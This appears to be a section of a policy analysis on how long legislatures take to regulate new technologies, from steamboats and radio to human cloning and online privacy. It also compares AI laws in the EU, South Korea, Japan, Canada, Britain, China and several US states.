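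Gwern Branwen's *Regulatory lags for New Technology* (2013) is an early attempt to collect examples with AI in mind. Branwen, an independent researcher, distinguishes regulatory delay, in which a working product such as a new drug may wait years before anyone can legally sell it, from lag, in which people can use a technology at once and any rules come later. Software mostly faces lag. Branwen estimates lags of about 30 years for hacking, more than five for high-frequency trading (computers buying and selling shares in fractions of a second) and more than six for self-driving cars, and infers that AI could advance for five years or more without meaningful political control.

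The length of the wait depends on which start and end dates are chosen. Phone hackers were at work by the mid-1960s and Congress passed its first computer crime law in 1984, a gap of about 20 years. The gap approaches 30 years only if it is measured to the start of regular prosecutions, which were still sporadic in the early 1990s. High-frequency trading became possible in 1998 but stayed marginal until 2005. In the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, and on June 10 the Securities and Exchange Commission published rules that paused trading in a share after a 10% move in five minutes. Regulators therefore took 12 years, five years or five weeks, depending on the start date, and the wait continues if only an act of Congress counts.

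For self-driving cars, Branwen counts from 2005, when several vehicles finished a desert race run by the Defense Department's research agency, to 2011, when Nevada passed the first state law. But that law looks more like the end of a delay than of a lag, because a lobbyist had asked for it so that the state could test and certify the cars. Congress has still not passed a law on self-driving cars, 21 years after the race.

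Branwen's inference about AI has held up well for Congress, since four years after ChatGPT appeared, no federal statute imposes safety duties on frontier developers. It has been less accurate for government as a whole, because three large states have passed laws and the Commerce Department cut off Anthropic's newest models within a day.

### When to start the clock

American aviation is the usual example of slow legislation. The Wright brothers flew in December 1903, and Congress passed its first law on civil flying, the Air Commerce Act, in May 1926. People call that a 23-year wait, though it was closer to 22 and a half years. It is just as defensible to measure the wait from other starting points.

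| Start of the clock | Date | Wait until May 1926 |
|---|---|---|
| First powered flight | December 1903 | 22 years |
| First death of a passenger | September 1908 | 18 years |
| First scheduled airline, in Florida | January 1914 | 12 years |
| First federal airmail | May 1918 | 8 years |
| First bill sent to Congress | February 1919 | 7 years |
| Crash of the navy airship *Shenandoah* | September 1925 | 8 months |

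The best date to start counting from depends on the question. For judging whether a legislature protects people in time, the first serious harm is a sensible starting point. For estimating how long an existing bill might take, the first bill is more useful, although any member can introduce one just for publicity. First use is the worst choice for most purposes. Hardly anyone needed air traffic rules in 1903, when the first airplane flew, and for the same reason the count for AI should not start with the first AI programs of the 1950s. The wait so far is four years counting from ChatGPT's release, and two counting from the first bill to require safeguards from developers of the largest models, in December 2024.

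The seven years after the first aviation bill also show that Congress can delay a law for reasons other than disagreement about safety. NASA (2024), in a history of its predecessor, the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, describes only minor disagreement over how much to regulate flying and a bitter fight over which part of the government would do it. President Woodrow Wilson sent Congress a proposal in the last week of a session, and it got lost in the rush. In December 1920 he sent another plan, which he said had the "hearty approval" of the departments concerned (National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (1921)), but it also failed. NASA says that Congress at this stage was "not opposed, just indifferent and preoccupied with other business."

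The Senate passed a bill in February 1922, but it died in a House committee whose chairman, Samuel Winslow, had been hearing from midwestern manufacturers suspicious of their eastern rivals. The advisory committee then helped defeat bills it had wanted for years, because it feared they would lead the Commerce Department to absorb it. Downs's *Calvin Coolidge, Dwight Morrow, and the Air Commerce Act of 1926* reports that Congress couldn't even create a standing committee on aviation, because existing committees wanted to keep their shares of the subject. Members of Congress are now having the same argument over an AI committee.

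The *Shenandoah* crash killed 14 people and set off a public quarrel about military flying. President Calvin Coolidge asked a banker friend, Dwight Morrow, to lead a board of inquiry, which reported in just over a month. Congress then passed a short, loosely worded bill. The last dispute was whether federal rules should cover flights within a single state. Negotiators limited federal licensing to interstate and international flying but made everyone on the airways obey federal traffic rules. According to Downs, the states never used the powers this left them. A federal AI law might settle the preemption dispute in the same way, by dividing the subject between federal and state governments.

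### Fourteen technologies

The table compares 14 technologies on the same questions. "First use" means the first working use, normally in the United States, and "binding" means that private people or companies had to obey.

| Technology | First use | First serious harm | First bill in Congress | First binding federal law | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboats | 1807 | 1816, boiler explosion in Ohio | 1824 | 1838 (weak); 1852 | *Moselle* explosion |
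| Railways | 1830 | 1833, fatal derailment in New Jersey | By 1874 | 1887 (rates); 1893 (safety) | Court ruling against state rate laws |
| Food and drugs | No clear date | 1858, tainted milk scandal in New York | 1879 | 1906 | *The Jungle*, a novel about meatpacking |
| Radio broadcasting | 1920 | 1926, widespread interference | 1922 | 1927 | Loss of federal authority |
| Aviation | 1903 | 1908, first passenger death | 1919 | 1926 | *Shenandoah* crash and Morrow's report |
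| Cars | 1893 | 1899, first known death | By 1959 (safety) | 1966 | Ralph Nader's book, and General Motors' spying on him |
| Nuclear energy | 1942 | 1945, Hiroshima | 1945 | 1946 | End of the war |
| Computer crime | Mid-1960s | 1973, New York bank fraud | 1977 | 1984 | Teenage hackers and the film *WarGames* |
| Genetic discrimination | Early 1970s | Early 1970s, stigma for sickle-cell carriers | 1995 | 2008 | No single event |
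| Human cloning | 1996 (a sheep) | None known | 1997 | **None by December 2026** | |
| Embryo editing | 2015 | 2018, edited twins in China | 2015 | 2015 (spending rider) | Chinese experiment |
| Online privacy | 1994 | 1999, murder by a stalker who bought his victim's details online | 1997 | **No general law by December 2026**; 1998 for children | FTC survey (children) |
| Self-driving cars | 2005 | 2018, pedestrian killed in Arizona | 2017 | **None by December 2026** | |
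| Stablecoins | 2014 | 2022, collapse of TerraUSD | 2019 | 2025 | Industry campaign |

Stablecoins are digital tokens designed to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar.

Several of these dates depend on what counts as a technology's start or its first law, and another reasonable table could differ from this one by a decade in several places. John Fitch carried paying passengers by steamboat in 1790, 17 years before Robert Fulton's first commercial success. Congress regulated imported drugs in 1848, long before it regulated American ones. Federal rules covered ships' radio from 1910. In 1996 Congress stopped group health plans from treating genetic information alone as a pre-existing condition.

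Of the 13 technologies with a clear date of first use, only radio broadcasting, nuclear energy and embryo editing had a binding law within ten years. Congress looks much quicker when the wait is counted from the first bill, with seven of the 14 technologies getting a law within about seven years. The other seven took 13 years or more, or still have no law.

### Steamboats: a weak law in 1838 and a working one in 1852

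Steamboats brought the first federal safety regulation, and Congress had many chances to pass it sooner. In 1824 the *Aetna* blew up in New York harbor and killed 13 people. A House bill to look into outlawing high-pressure boilers failed after leaving committee. Alabama passed its own inspection law in 1826, and several states followed. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* calls these state laws "virtually ineffective" because they covered only travel inside each state. In 1830 the *Helen McGregor* exploded near Memphis and killed about 60 people. The Treasury paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to study the causes of such explosions, probably the first federal research grant, but a bill for inspections failed in 1832.

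By 1838 steamboat explosions had killed more than 2,000 Americans, and two State of the Union addresses had called for a solution, according to Routledge's *Exploding Steamboats, Senate Debates, and Technical Reports*. The Senate passed a bill early that year. In April the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati, killing 151 people, and the House finally acted. The disaster mattered because the bill was already halfway through Congress, whereas no bill had been ready when steamboats exploded in 1824 and 1830.

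Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, describe how badly the 1838 law worked. It required two inspections a year but didn't say what inspectors should look for. Inspectors' only pay was a $5 fee from the boat owner for each inspection, so many inspections were careless or fraudulent. Congress also made any explosion count as evidence of negligence, which should have made it easy to sue, but few people did, partly because many owners had too little money to be worth suing. That is a problem for anyone who, like Dickinson, would rely on general negligence law for AI.

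Congress replaced the system in 1852. According to the encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852*, seven boiler explosions had killed more than 700 people in the previous eight months. That number looks high, since the data in Langlois and colleagues imply only about 240 explosion deaths on the western rivers in all of 1852, though the larger figure may include other waters. Under the new law, the president appointed nine supervising inspectors (Mystic Seaport's *Steamboat Regulatory Documents*). The government now paid for inspections, which western boat owners had wanted. Inspectors had to test every boiler each year with water at one and a half times its working pressure, and could license engineers and pilots.

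Langlois and colleagues tested both laws with a regression on explosions per mile traveled from 1825 to 1860, allowing for the long-term trend, the age of the fleet and crowding. The 1838 law had no detectable effect, while the 1852 law was associated with a fall of roughly 65%. But steamboats were already getting safer every decade, and better water pumps and gauges came into use around 1850. When the researchers moved the assumed date of the 1852 law to 1854 or 1856, they still found a drop, though a less certain one. The law probably caused some of the improvement but not all of it.

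A forecasting question that asked only whether Congress would pass a steamboat safety law would have resolved "yes" in 1838, 14 years before people got much protection. Meanwhile, more people were at risk as passenger travel on the western rivers grew from 31 million miles in 1825 to 385 million in 1838 and 1.4 billion in 1852. Brookings' *History's message about regulating AI* argues that older technologies spread slowly enough for the law to catch up, citing the spindle, which took almost 120 years to spread outside Europe. The steamboat does not fit that argument very well, and AI fits it even less.

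### Radio: seven months without a regulator

In 1912 Congress required radio operators to get a license from the Commerce Department. The law was meant for ships and amateurs, and it said little about what the department could do with a station that wanted a different wavelength. After broadcasting began in earnest in 1920, Herbert Hoover, then Commerce Secretary, assigned wavelengths and hours anyway, and most stations complied. Broadcasters themselves asked for a stronger law at a series of national conferences, and the first bill appeared in 1922.

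A Chicago station owned by the Zenith company broke the arrangement by moving to a wavelength that Hoover had not assigned it. In April 1926 a federal court ruled that the department had no power to stop it. On July 8 the acting attorney general agreed that Hoover could not limit stations' wavelengths, power or hours. Congress had adjourned five days earlier. The House and Senate had each passed a radio bill but hadn't agreed on whether the Commerce Secretary or an independent commission should be in charge.

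Almost 200 new stations went on the air over the next seven months, and many of the old ones changed wavelength or raised their power. As the Supreme Court recalled in 1943, "With everybody on the air, nobody could be heard." Courts might have sorted this out eventually. In November 1926 an Illinois judge protected the *Chicago Tribune*'s station from a newcomer by treating its established wavelength rather like property. Congress passed the Radio Act in February 1927, before it was clear whether other courts would follow. The act gave licensing to a new commission for one year, after which most of the work was supposed to return to the secretary. This compromise let each chamber claim to have won. Congress kept extending the commission's powers and replaced it with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) in 1934.

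A radio law took seven months to pass after the old authority failed, even though almost everything favored it. People in millions of homes could hear the harm, the companies wanted a law, and both chambers had finished bills by then.

### Human cloning: two bans and no law

Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in February 1997. Within two weeks, President Bill Clinton had barred federal money for cloning people, and members of Congress had introduced bills to ban it outright. Polls found that around nine in ten Americans opposed cloning a child. This makes human cloning a good test of whether public agreement can produce a law quickly.

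One side wanted to outlaw all cloning of human embryos, including for stem cell research, while the other wanted to outlaw only placing a cloned embryo in a womb. In February 1998 a vote to begin debate on the stricter ban failed in the Senate, 42–54. The House passed a total ban by 265–162 in 2001 and by 241–155 in 2003, but the Senate did not vote on either. In 2007, with Democrats in charge, the House voted on the narrower ban under suspension of the rules, which requires a two-thirds majority. The ban failed, 204–213.

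Many members preferred no law to the other side's bill, as with the floor and ceiling bills on state AI law. Opponents of embryo research considered a ban that allowed cloning in the laboratory worse than no ban, because it would have given that research federal approval.

The pressure to pass a law also faded. Nobody is known to have cloned a person, and from 2006 scientists could make similar stem cells without embryos. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had claimed authority over cloning in 1998, so there was already some regulation. The lack of a statute may have done little harm, which is one reason Congress still hasn't passed one.

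### Embryo editing: a ban in eight months

In April 2015 a Chinese team reported that it had edited the genes of human embryos that could not have developed into babies. In June the House Appropriations Committee wrote a restriction into the bill that funds the FDA. Congress enacted it in December as part of the year's large spending package, with no separate floor debate or vote on the restriction.

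The rider, a single sentence about the FDA's budget, works as a ban because of a rule Congress made decades earlier. Anyone who wants to try a new treatment on people must first apply to the FDA, and may go ahead after 30 days if the agency doesn't object. The rider forbids the agency to acknowledge an application that involves an embryo with heritable genetic changes, and treats the application as never received. The 30 days therefore never start, and a clinic that went ahead anyway would be breaking the older law.

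Congress can't easily block frontier models by forbidding an agency to review applications, because developers don't need federal permission to release them. If Congress passed a licensing law for AI, opponents of a particular kind of model, or of the whole industry, could use the spending bill to block releases.

The rider passed quickly, but its wording also stops clinical trials of mitochondrial replacement, a technique that could let some women avoid passing on severe inherited diseases. It doesn't cover privately funded laboratory work, such as the embryo editing an Oregon team did in 2017. In 2019 a House subcommittee dropped the rider from its draft, and the full committee put it back within weeks.

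### Online privacy: almost 30 years of near agreement

The first general bills on internet privacy date from 1997. In June 1998 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) surveyed about 1,400 websites and found that more than 85% collected personal information, while only 14% disclosed anything about what they did with it. Senators introduced a bill on children's data in July, and it became law in October as part of that year's omnibus spending bill. The law requires websites to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from children under 13.

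Adults still have no general federal privacy law. The commission voted 3–2 in 2000 to ask Congress for one, but a new chairman withdrew the request the next year. After California passed its own privacy law in 2018, big technology companies that had resisted federal rules began asking for them, largely because a federal law could override California's. About 20 states now have broad privacy laws.

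In July 2022 the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved a general privacy bill 53–2. It would have overridden most state privacy laws and allowed some private lawsuits. Speaker Nancy Pelosi, a Californian, said the bill did not guarantee Californians the protections they already had, and the House never voted on it. Two years later the committee's leaders canceled a markup of the successor bill shortly before it was due to start.

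The FRONTIER Act is in a similar position. Companies want one national rule, California has its own law to protect, and members of both parties say they want a bill. The one real difference is that a major AI accident could be impossible to ignore, while privacy harms are scattered and mostly invisible.

### What the quicker cases had in common

To see what might speed up a law, we can split the 14 cases by the wait from first bill to first binding law. The wait was about seven years or less in seven cases, and in the other seven it was longer or has not ended.

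| Condition | Among the seven quicker cases | Among the seven slower or unfinished cases |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden loss of legal authority | Radio, nuclear energy | Railways |
| Visible disaster in the year before the law | Aviation, nuclear energy | Steamboats |
| Leading companies asked for a law | Radio, aviation, stablecoins | Online privacy, self-driving cars |
| Narrow scope | Embryo editing, computer crime | Genetic discrimination, human cloning |
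| Must-pass host | Embryo editing, computer crime | None |

Cars fit none of these conditions. After years of hearings, Nader's book and the news that General Motors had hired detectives to investigate him seem to have been enough to get a law passed.

Legislatures are pushed to act much more by the loss of an authority that people already rely on than by the lack of a law. Most new technologies start without a law, so its absence does little to prompt one. In October 1886 the Supreme Court ruled that states could not regulate rates on railway journeys that crossed state lines. Congress, which had been arguing about railway bills for more than a decade, passed the Interstate Commerce Act three months later. Similarly, Congress regulated nuclear energy soon after the Second World War because the army's wartime control could not go on indefinitely.

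The nearest equivalent for AI would be a court decision. If a judge ruled that export controls do not cover remote use of a model, the administration would lose the tool it used on Anthropic in June. A ruling that struck down California's frontier law would leave a different gap. If a bill was ready, either ruling would be a better reason to raise the estimated chance of a federal law than another alarming report.

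Disasters have sometimes helped laws pass, but not always. They helped in 1838 and 1925, and again in 1937, when a poisonous medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, killed more than 100 people. Congress had been considering a stronger drug law since 1933 and passed it in 1938. In each case a bill or a worked-out proposal already existed, as we would expect from Kingdon's theory of policy windows.

A disaster can also stop a bill. In September 2017 the House passed a bill that would have let companies put far more self-driving cars on the road and kept states from setting their own design standards. Six months later an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. CSIS's *Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking* notes that prosecutors later charged the person behind the wheel and not Uber, although the software had failed to recognize the victim as a pedestrian. After the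 crash several senators became more reluctant to loosen the rules, and the Senate never passed its version. An AI accident would probably help a bill that imposes duties, but could stop one that mostly overrides state law.

Industry demand for a law is hard to interpret without knowing what the companies wanted from it. Aviation companies needed customers to trust them, and the industry's leaders believed that flying could not reach its commercial potential without federal action, according to the FAA (2012). Broadcasters needed someone to stop interference. Stablecoin issuers wanted legal standing that would attract banks and cautious investors. In the two unfinished cases, online privacy and self-driving cars, companies mainly wanted protection from state laws. AI developers have mostly wanted the same protection. They may move toward wanting a law that helps customers trust them, as aviation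 companies did, if hospitals or banks start refusing to buy models that no outsider has checked.

Narrow bills pass faster on average, but the cloning ban did not pass quickly despite being about as narrow as a bill can be. The genetic discrimination law, which stops employers and health insurers from using people's genetic information against them, took 13 years even though the Senate twice passed a version of it unanimously.

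Attachment to a must-pass bill is the only condition in the table with no slow case as a counterexample. The first computer crime law passed as part of a 1984 spending resolution, and the children's privacy law is a third example. But this evidence is seriously biased, because we notice the riders that got through and forget the ones that negotiators threw out, such as the 2025 attempts to attach preemption and chip rules to the defense bill. To know how well the method works, we would need a list of everything that members tried to attach.

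### Too few cases, chosen too late

Fourteen cases are too few to separate five possible causes. Moving one or two technologies across the dividing line would change most rows of the table. Deciding whether a law was "narrow" also leaves a lot of room for wishful thinking. Radio had several advantages at once, so nobody can say which one mattered.

The choice of cases is a bigger problem, because people remember technologies that ended in a famous law or a famous failure and forget those that nobody asked Congress to regulate. They also tend to pick harms that turned out to be real, whereas someone making the list in 1825 or 1925 would have included several scares that came to nothing. High-frequency trading, from Branwen's notes, would be one more case without a statute. A better study of regulatory lag would sample issues from old newspapers or committee hearings before checking how they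 ended, as Baumgartner and colleagues did with lobbying reports.

The dates come from different political systems. The modern filibuster did not exist in 1838, and the Senate had no cloture rule until 1917. Of the five most recent cases, from cloning to stablecoins, one has produced a general law, one has produced a spending rider, and three have no law yet. That record is worse than that of the older cases, partly because the newer technologies have had less time. Regulating steamboats also looked hopeless in 1834.

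### Quick laws and lasting mistakes

A law passed after a short lag can be badly drafted. The 1984 computer crime law was so narrow that Congress rewrote it two years later. The new version made it a crime to exceed "authorized access" to a computer, but it didn't make clear what that meant. Prosecutors and employers argued for decades that breaking a website's terms or an office policy could qualify. The Supreme Court settled much of the question only in 2021, in a case about a police officer who had looked up a license plate for money.

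The Telecommunications Act of 1996 is the closest Congress has come to rewriting the rules for a whole industry during a technological change. Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026) reviews it 30 years on. Before the act, telephone, cable and broadcasting had separate rules because each had its own kind of network, but those divisions made little sense once all three carried digital data. Congress let each industry enter the others' markets and told the FCC to keep the established companies from shutting out newcomers. The FCC conducted more than 100 rulemakings and other actions to carry this out.

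The results were mixed at best. Local phone companies merged until much of the old AT&T monopoly had reassembled, cable consolidated into a few national firms, and broadcast ownership became more concentrated. Brookings still defends the approach of regulating how powerful companies behave instead of trying to predict the technology, and recommends it for AI, starting with fair access to computing power and models. This is sensible advice about competition, but it helps less with dangerous capabilities, where wider access to a model can make the problem worse.

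Brookings is also not quite right to say that the act did not address the internet. In June 1995 the Senate voted 84–16 to add the Communications Decency Act, which made it a crime to show indecent material to minors online. The Supreme Court struck down that ban in June 1997, about 16 months after Clinton signed it. Section 230, a less noticed part, survived. It protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post, and the largest social networks grew under its protection.

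Members of both parties want to change Section 230, but in opposite directions. CSIS explains that many Democrats would remove protection from sites that spread harmful posts, while many Republicans would remove it from sites that take too many posts down. Congress has made only one substantial change, a 2018 exception for sex trafficking. Few members thought much about this early provision, but it has survived almost 30 years of complaints because any replacement would lose one party's votes.

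## Comparing other legislatures that faced the same technology

Earlier technologies differ so much from one another that it is hard to tell whether Congress was slow because of its own rules or because of the technology. AI allows a cleaner comparison because other legislatures have dealt with the same models, mostly from the same few companies, in the same years. Differences in what they passed are therefore more likely to come from their institutions. These legislatures aren't independent cases, though, because lawmakers copy one another's bills.

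The fifth column of the table counts the bodies whose consent each measure needed, by law or in practice.

| Measure | Proposed | Passed | In force | Bodies that had to agree | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | April 2021 | June 2024 | August 2024, in stages | 3: Commission, Parliament, Council | Partly applied |
| EU amendment | November 2025 | July 2026 | July 2026 | 3, as above | In force |
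| South Korea, AI Basic Act | July 2020 | December 2024 | January 2026 | 2: Assembly, president | In force, most fines deferred |
| Japan, AI promotion law | February 2025 | May 2025 | June to September 2025 | 2: both houses | In force, penalties in draft |
| Canada, AI and Data Act | June 2022 | Never | Never | 2: Commons, Senate | Died January 2025 |
| United Kingdom, frontier AI bill | Promised July 2024 | Not passed | | 1 in practice: Commons | Still a promise |
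| China, generative AI rules | April 2023 | July 2023 | August 2023 | 1: central government | In force, no general AI statute |
| Colorado, AI discrimination law | April 2024 | May 2024 | Planned for February 2026 | 3: two chambers, governor | Postponed before it took effect |
| California, frontier law | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 3, as above | In force |
| New York, frontier law | March 2025 | December 2025 | 2027 | 3, as above | Signed |
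| Illinois, frontier law | 2025–26 legislature | Mid-2026 | 2027 | 3, as above | Signed |

Outside the United States, only the EU and South Korea have passed legislation that puts safety duties on frontier developers. Congress is in much the same position as the legislatures of Britain, Canada and Japan, so its record on AI is less unusual than its critics suggest.

### Consents and party control

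Having few veto players, the bodies that must agree to a law, helps only a government that wants the law. In Britain, a government with a majority in the House of Commons can pass almost any bill, and the House of Lords can only delay it. Labour won a majority of more than 170 seats in July 2024 and promised the same month to put requirements on developers of the most powerful models, but it has not passed a bill. British newspapers reported in early 2025 that ministers were holding the bill back, partly to stay in step with the Trump administration.

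China regulates generative AI through its agencies and still has no general AI statute. Its internet regulator published draft rules in April 2023 and issued the final version with six other agencies in July, and the rules took effect in August. Companies whose public services could sway opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The central government's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 listed a general AI law, but the 2025 plan did not. On November 3, 2026, the country's economic planning agency said that China would speed up AI legislation, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. When agencies can regulate without a statute, legislators have much less reason to write one. The Commerce Department's export controls have the same effect in the United States, to a lesser degree.

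Canada's failure looks more like what happens in Congress. The government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as the third part of a privacy bill. The text left its central term, "high-impact system," for later regulations to define, and in late 2023 the government's responsible minister proposed long amendments to its own bill. The governing Liberals had no majority in the House of Commons. The bill was still in committee on January 6, 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and ended the session, which killed the bill.

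South Korea is the best evidence that divided government need not stop an AI law. The opposition controlled the National Assembly under a conservative president, Yoon Suk Yeol. According to the OECD's *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), members first introduced a bill in July 2020, and the Assembly elected in 2024 merged 19 bills by agreement between the parties. The science committee approved the result on November 26, 2024. Yoon declared martial law a week later, and the Assembly impeached him on December 14. It passed the AI Basic Act on December 26 by 260 votes to 1.

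The Korean law passed 53 months after the first bill was introduced, but only about seven months after the start of the Assembly that passed it. The second number is probably the better guide to how long a willing legislature needs. The act was also easy to vote for because it combines support for research, data centers and startups with duties on companies. The sponsors of the Great American AI Act put the support and the duties in separate bills, and the bill with the duties stalled. However, Canada also bundled its AI rules with other measures, and they still failed to pass.

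The American states are the most useful comparison because they share Congress's parties, voters and companies. Like a federal bill, a state bill has to get through two chambers and an executive, but none of the four states in the table has an equivalent of the Senate's 60-vote cloture rule. Democrats controlled both chambers and the governor's office in all four.

One-party control of a state's government wasn't enough by itself to make AI bills law. In September 2024 California's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter frontier AI bill that Democrats had sent him. Connecticut's Senate passed an AI bill in 2024 and again in 2025, but Governor Ned Lamont, also a Democrat, opposed both, and the House never voted on either. On May 1, 2026, the state finally passed a bill covering employment, consumer systems and young people, Broadband Breakfast reported. In Utah, where Republicans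 control the legislature and the governorship, Fiefia's bill failed after the White House objected.

The executive's position on regulation seems to matter more than its party. This fits the lobbying study of 98 federal issues, in which the administration's position made more difference than money. It also means the states' success can't be credited only to their passing bills by simple majority. Republicans have held the presidency and majorities in Congress since January 2025, but for most of that time the president did not want duties on developers. A state with no filibuster and a governor opposed to such duties would probably have passed as little as Congress did.

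### Home companies and borrowed texts

Large local AI companies have not always kept governments from regulating AI. California is home to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and was the first state to pass a frontier safety law. China has DeepSeek and Alibaba, and regulated generative AI before anyone else in the table. Canada and Britain have much smaller developers and no comparable law.

Local companies have more influence on what a law contains. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy pressed the other EU governments to let developers of foundation models regulate themselves. France's Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha, both hoping to compete with American developers, had lobbied for looser rules. The negotiators kept binding duties but put the heaviest on the few models above the computing threshold. In California, the bill that Newsom vetoed would have required developers to test the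 largest models for dangerous abilities and be able to shut them down. Anthropic endorsed the 2025 law, which, according to Fortune, relies on disclosure and whistleblower protection instead.

A legislature's speed is more closely related to whether it has a text to copy than to how many consents a bill needs or where the companies are located. California took two bills and 19 months to enact its law. New York's governor then negotiated changes that brought the state's bill closer to California's, and Illinois built on both, with the stated aim of a state-driven national standard. Colorado's sponsors adapted Connecticut's 2024 bill and passed theirs in four weeks, two years before Connecticut passed its own.

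The cause could run the other way, since legislators who have decided to pass a law will look for a model. Congress has also had a model in the FRONTIER Act since July, and the act's sponsors could draw on the California and New York laws.

Thirty-one states have also set up committees to study AI, according to *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026). The 18 reports these committees had published emphasized benefits more than risks. The paper cites earlier research in which states with AI committees were more likely to pass consumer protection laws on AI. But states interested in AI are more likely to create a committee, so the committees may have contributed little to passing those laws. Most state legislatures have far fewer staff than Congress, which is another reason to doubt that a lack of expertise is what stops federal bills.

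### What the European Union postponed

The EU passed the AI Act, the broadest AI law in the world, even though three institutions had to agree to it. Only the Commission can propose a law, and the Parliament and the Council, which represents the 27 national governments, must then agree on the same text. Most of the AI Act borrows its method from European product safety law. A company shows that a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants, meets technical standards, much as a maker of toys or elevators does. The method gave the drafters a ready structure, but it depends on standards that other bodies have to write.

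They didn't write them in time. In November 2025 the Commission proposed an amendment, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025). The table compares the dates in the final version, using Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) and the text of the amendment.

| Duty | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Bans, for example on social scoring | February 2, 2025 | No change |
| Duties on general-purpose models | August 2, 2025, with fines from August 2026 | No change |
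| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026, for systems already on sale |
| High-risk uses, including hiring, credit and policing | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk products, including medical devices and toys | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Ban on sexual images made without consent | None | December 2026 |

The European Union's official reason for the delay, given in the recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is that standards and national enforcement authorities were behind schedule, so keeping the old date would have raised companies' costs without justification. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice president in charge, said the change was "not about backing down from the rules." But TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* also mentions media reports that American and European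 technology companies had lobbied for looser rules, and that Washington had raised concerns.

Both explanations are probably right. Joerg Heidrich, an IT lawyer quoted in The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity*, thought that hardly anyone could have met the August 2026 date, which supports the official account. But late standards don't explain why the amendment also softened a duty to ensure that staff understand AI into a duty to "take measures to support" that understanding, or why it extended relief for small companies to somewhat larger ones.

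The 16-month delay also weakens the law by letting companies bring many more high-risk systems to market under an exemption. A system already on the market when the rules start is generally exempt until its design changes significantly, and the exemption covers every later unit of the same type and model.

Law professor Vera Lúcia Raposo makes the opposite criticism in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), arguing that the act demands too much of high-risk systems, that the changes are "more cosmetic than real," and that Brussels only gave itself more time. Critics who want more regulation and critics who want less can therefore agree that the postponement solved little. Legal 500 advises companies not to plan on another extension, because lawmakers chose fixed dates instead of tying them to the publication of standards. That is sound legal advice, but lawmakers have already moved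 the deadline once and could do so again.

None of this postponed the duties on frontier developers. Since August 2025, companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU have had to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of models above the computing threshold must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. The EU has therefore reached grade 3 for frontier developers, even though headlines described the act as delayed.

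The amendment went through in eight months, compared with 38 for the original act. Negotiators reached a deal on May 7, 2026. The Parliament approved it on June 16 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. It took effect on July 27, less than a week before the old deadline for high-risk uses.

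That deadline explains much of the speed. If the talks had failed, duties that few companies were ready for would have applied automatically, so all three institutions had a reason to settle. The deadline for Section 702 had the opposite effect in Congress, where enough members were willing to let the law lapse. The amendment also gave the Parliament a ban on "nudification" apps that it could defend to voters, following a scandal over sexual images made with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI.

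### Passing a law quickly and making it work

Colorado passed its law faster than any other legislature in the table. The bill, introduced on April 10, 2024, would require companies to take reasonable care that AI used in decisions such as hiring and lending does not discriminate. It passed four weeks later, on May 8, the last day of the session. Governor Jared Polis signed it while asking legislators to change it before it took effect. They couldn't agree on how, and in August 2025 a special session postponed the start from February to June 30, 2026. The argument over what the law should say went on for more than two years after it passed.

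Japan passed its AI law in three months. The government submitted the bill on February 28, 2025, and the lower house approved it on April 24, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. It became law on May 28. The ruling coalition had lost its lower house majority the previous autumn, but the bill contained little for the opposition to contest. It only requires companies to cooperate with government policy, with no penalty for refusing, according to Taylor Wessing (2025), another law firm. It is a grade 1 law on the scale of outcomes.

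Eighteen months later, Japan's government wants to strengthen its AI law. Infobae's *Japón prepara multas para las empresas de IA, incluidas las extranjeras* (2026) reports that an official panel presented a draft on November 27, 2026, in which it acknowledged that some providers had not cooperated with its inquiries. Providers of high-performance services, including foreign ones with enough Japanese users, would have to block answers that help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. They would also have to tell the government about serious harm. The government would first recommend a correction and then order one, and it could punish only a company that ignored the order or a demand for information. Nikkei put the maximum fine at 100 million yen, about $627,000, though the draft sets no figure. The FRONTIER Act's ordinary penalty for a single day is larger than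 that.

Japan's government expects to send the stronger bill to parliament in 2027. If it passes, Japan will be a counterexample to the worry that a weak first law blocks a stronger one. But that worry came from a model of a legislature with a filibuster and a presidential veto, and Japan has neither. Japan's experience is still useful evidence about disclosure, because officials learned from the weak law which companies would ignore them.

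South Korea passed a stronger law, but its science ministry is deferring most investigations and fines for at least a year, except after serious harm such as a death, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. The act covers systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as the FRONTIER Act, if they also use state-of-the-art technology and could broadly affect fundamental rights. Operators of these systems must identify, assess and reduce risks. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000.

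The South Korean government had 13 months to prepare for the AI Basic Act and did not finish. Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* judges the preparations "insufficient", although the law called for several new bodies and lower-level rules before it took effect. The National Assembly amended the act on December 30, 2025, three weeks before the start date. Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026) reported that half a year after the act took effect, companies were still unsure which systems counted as "high-impact."

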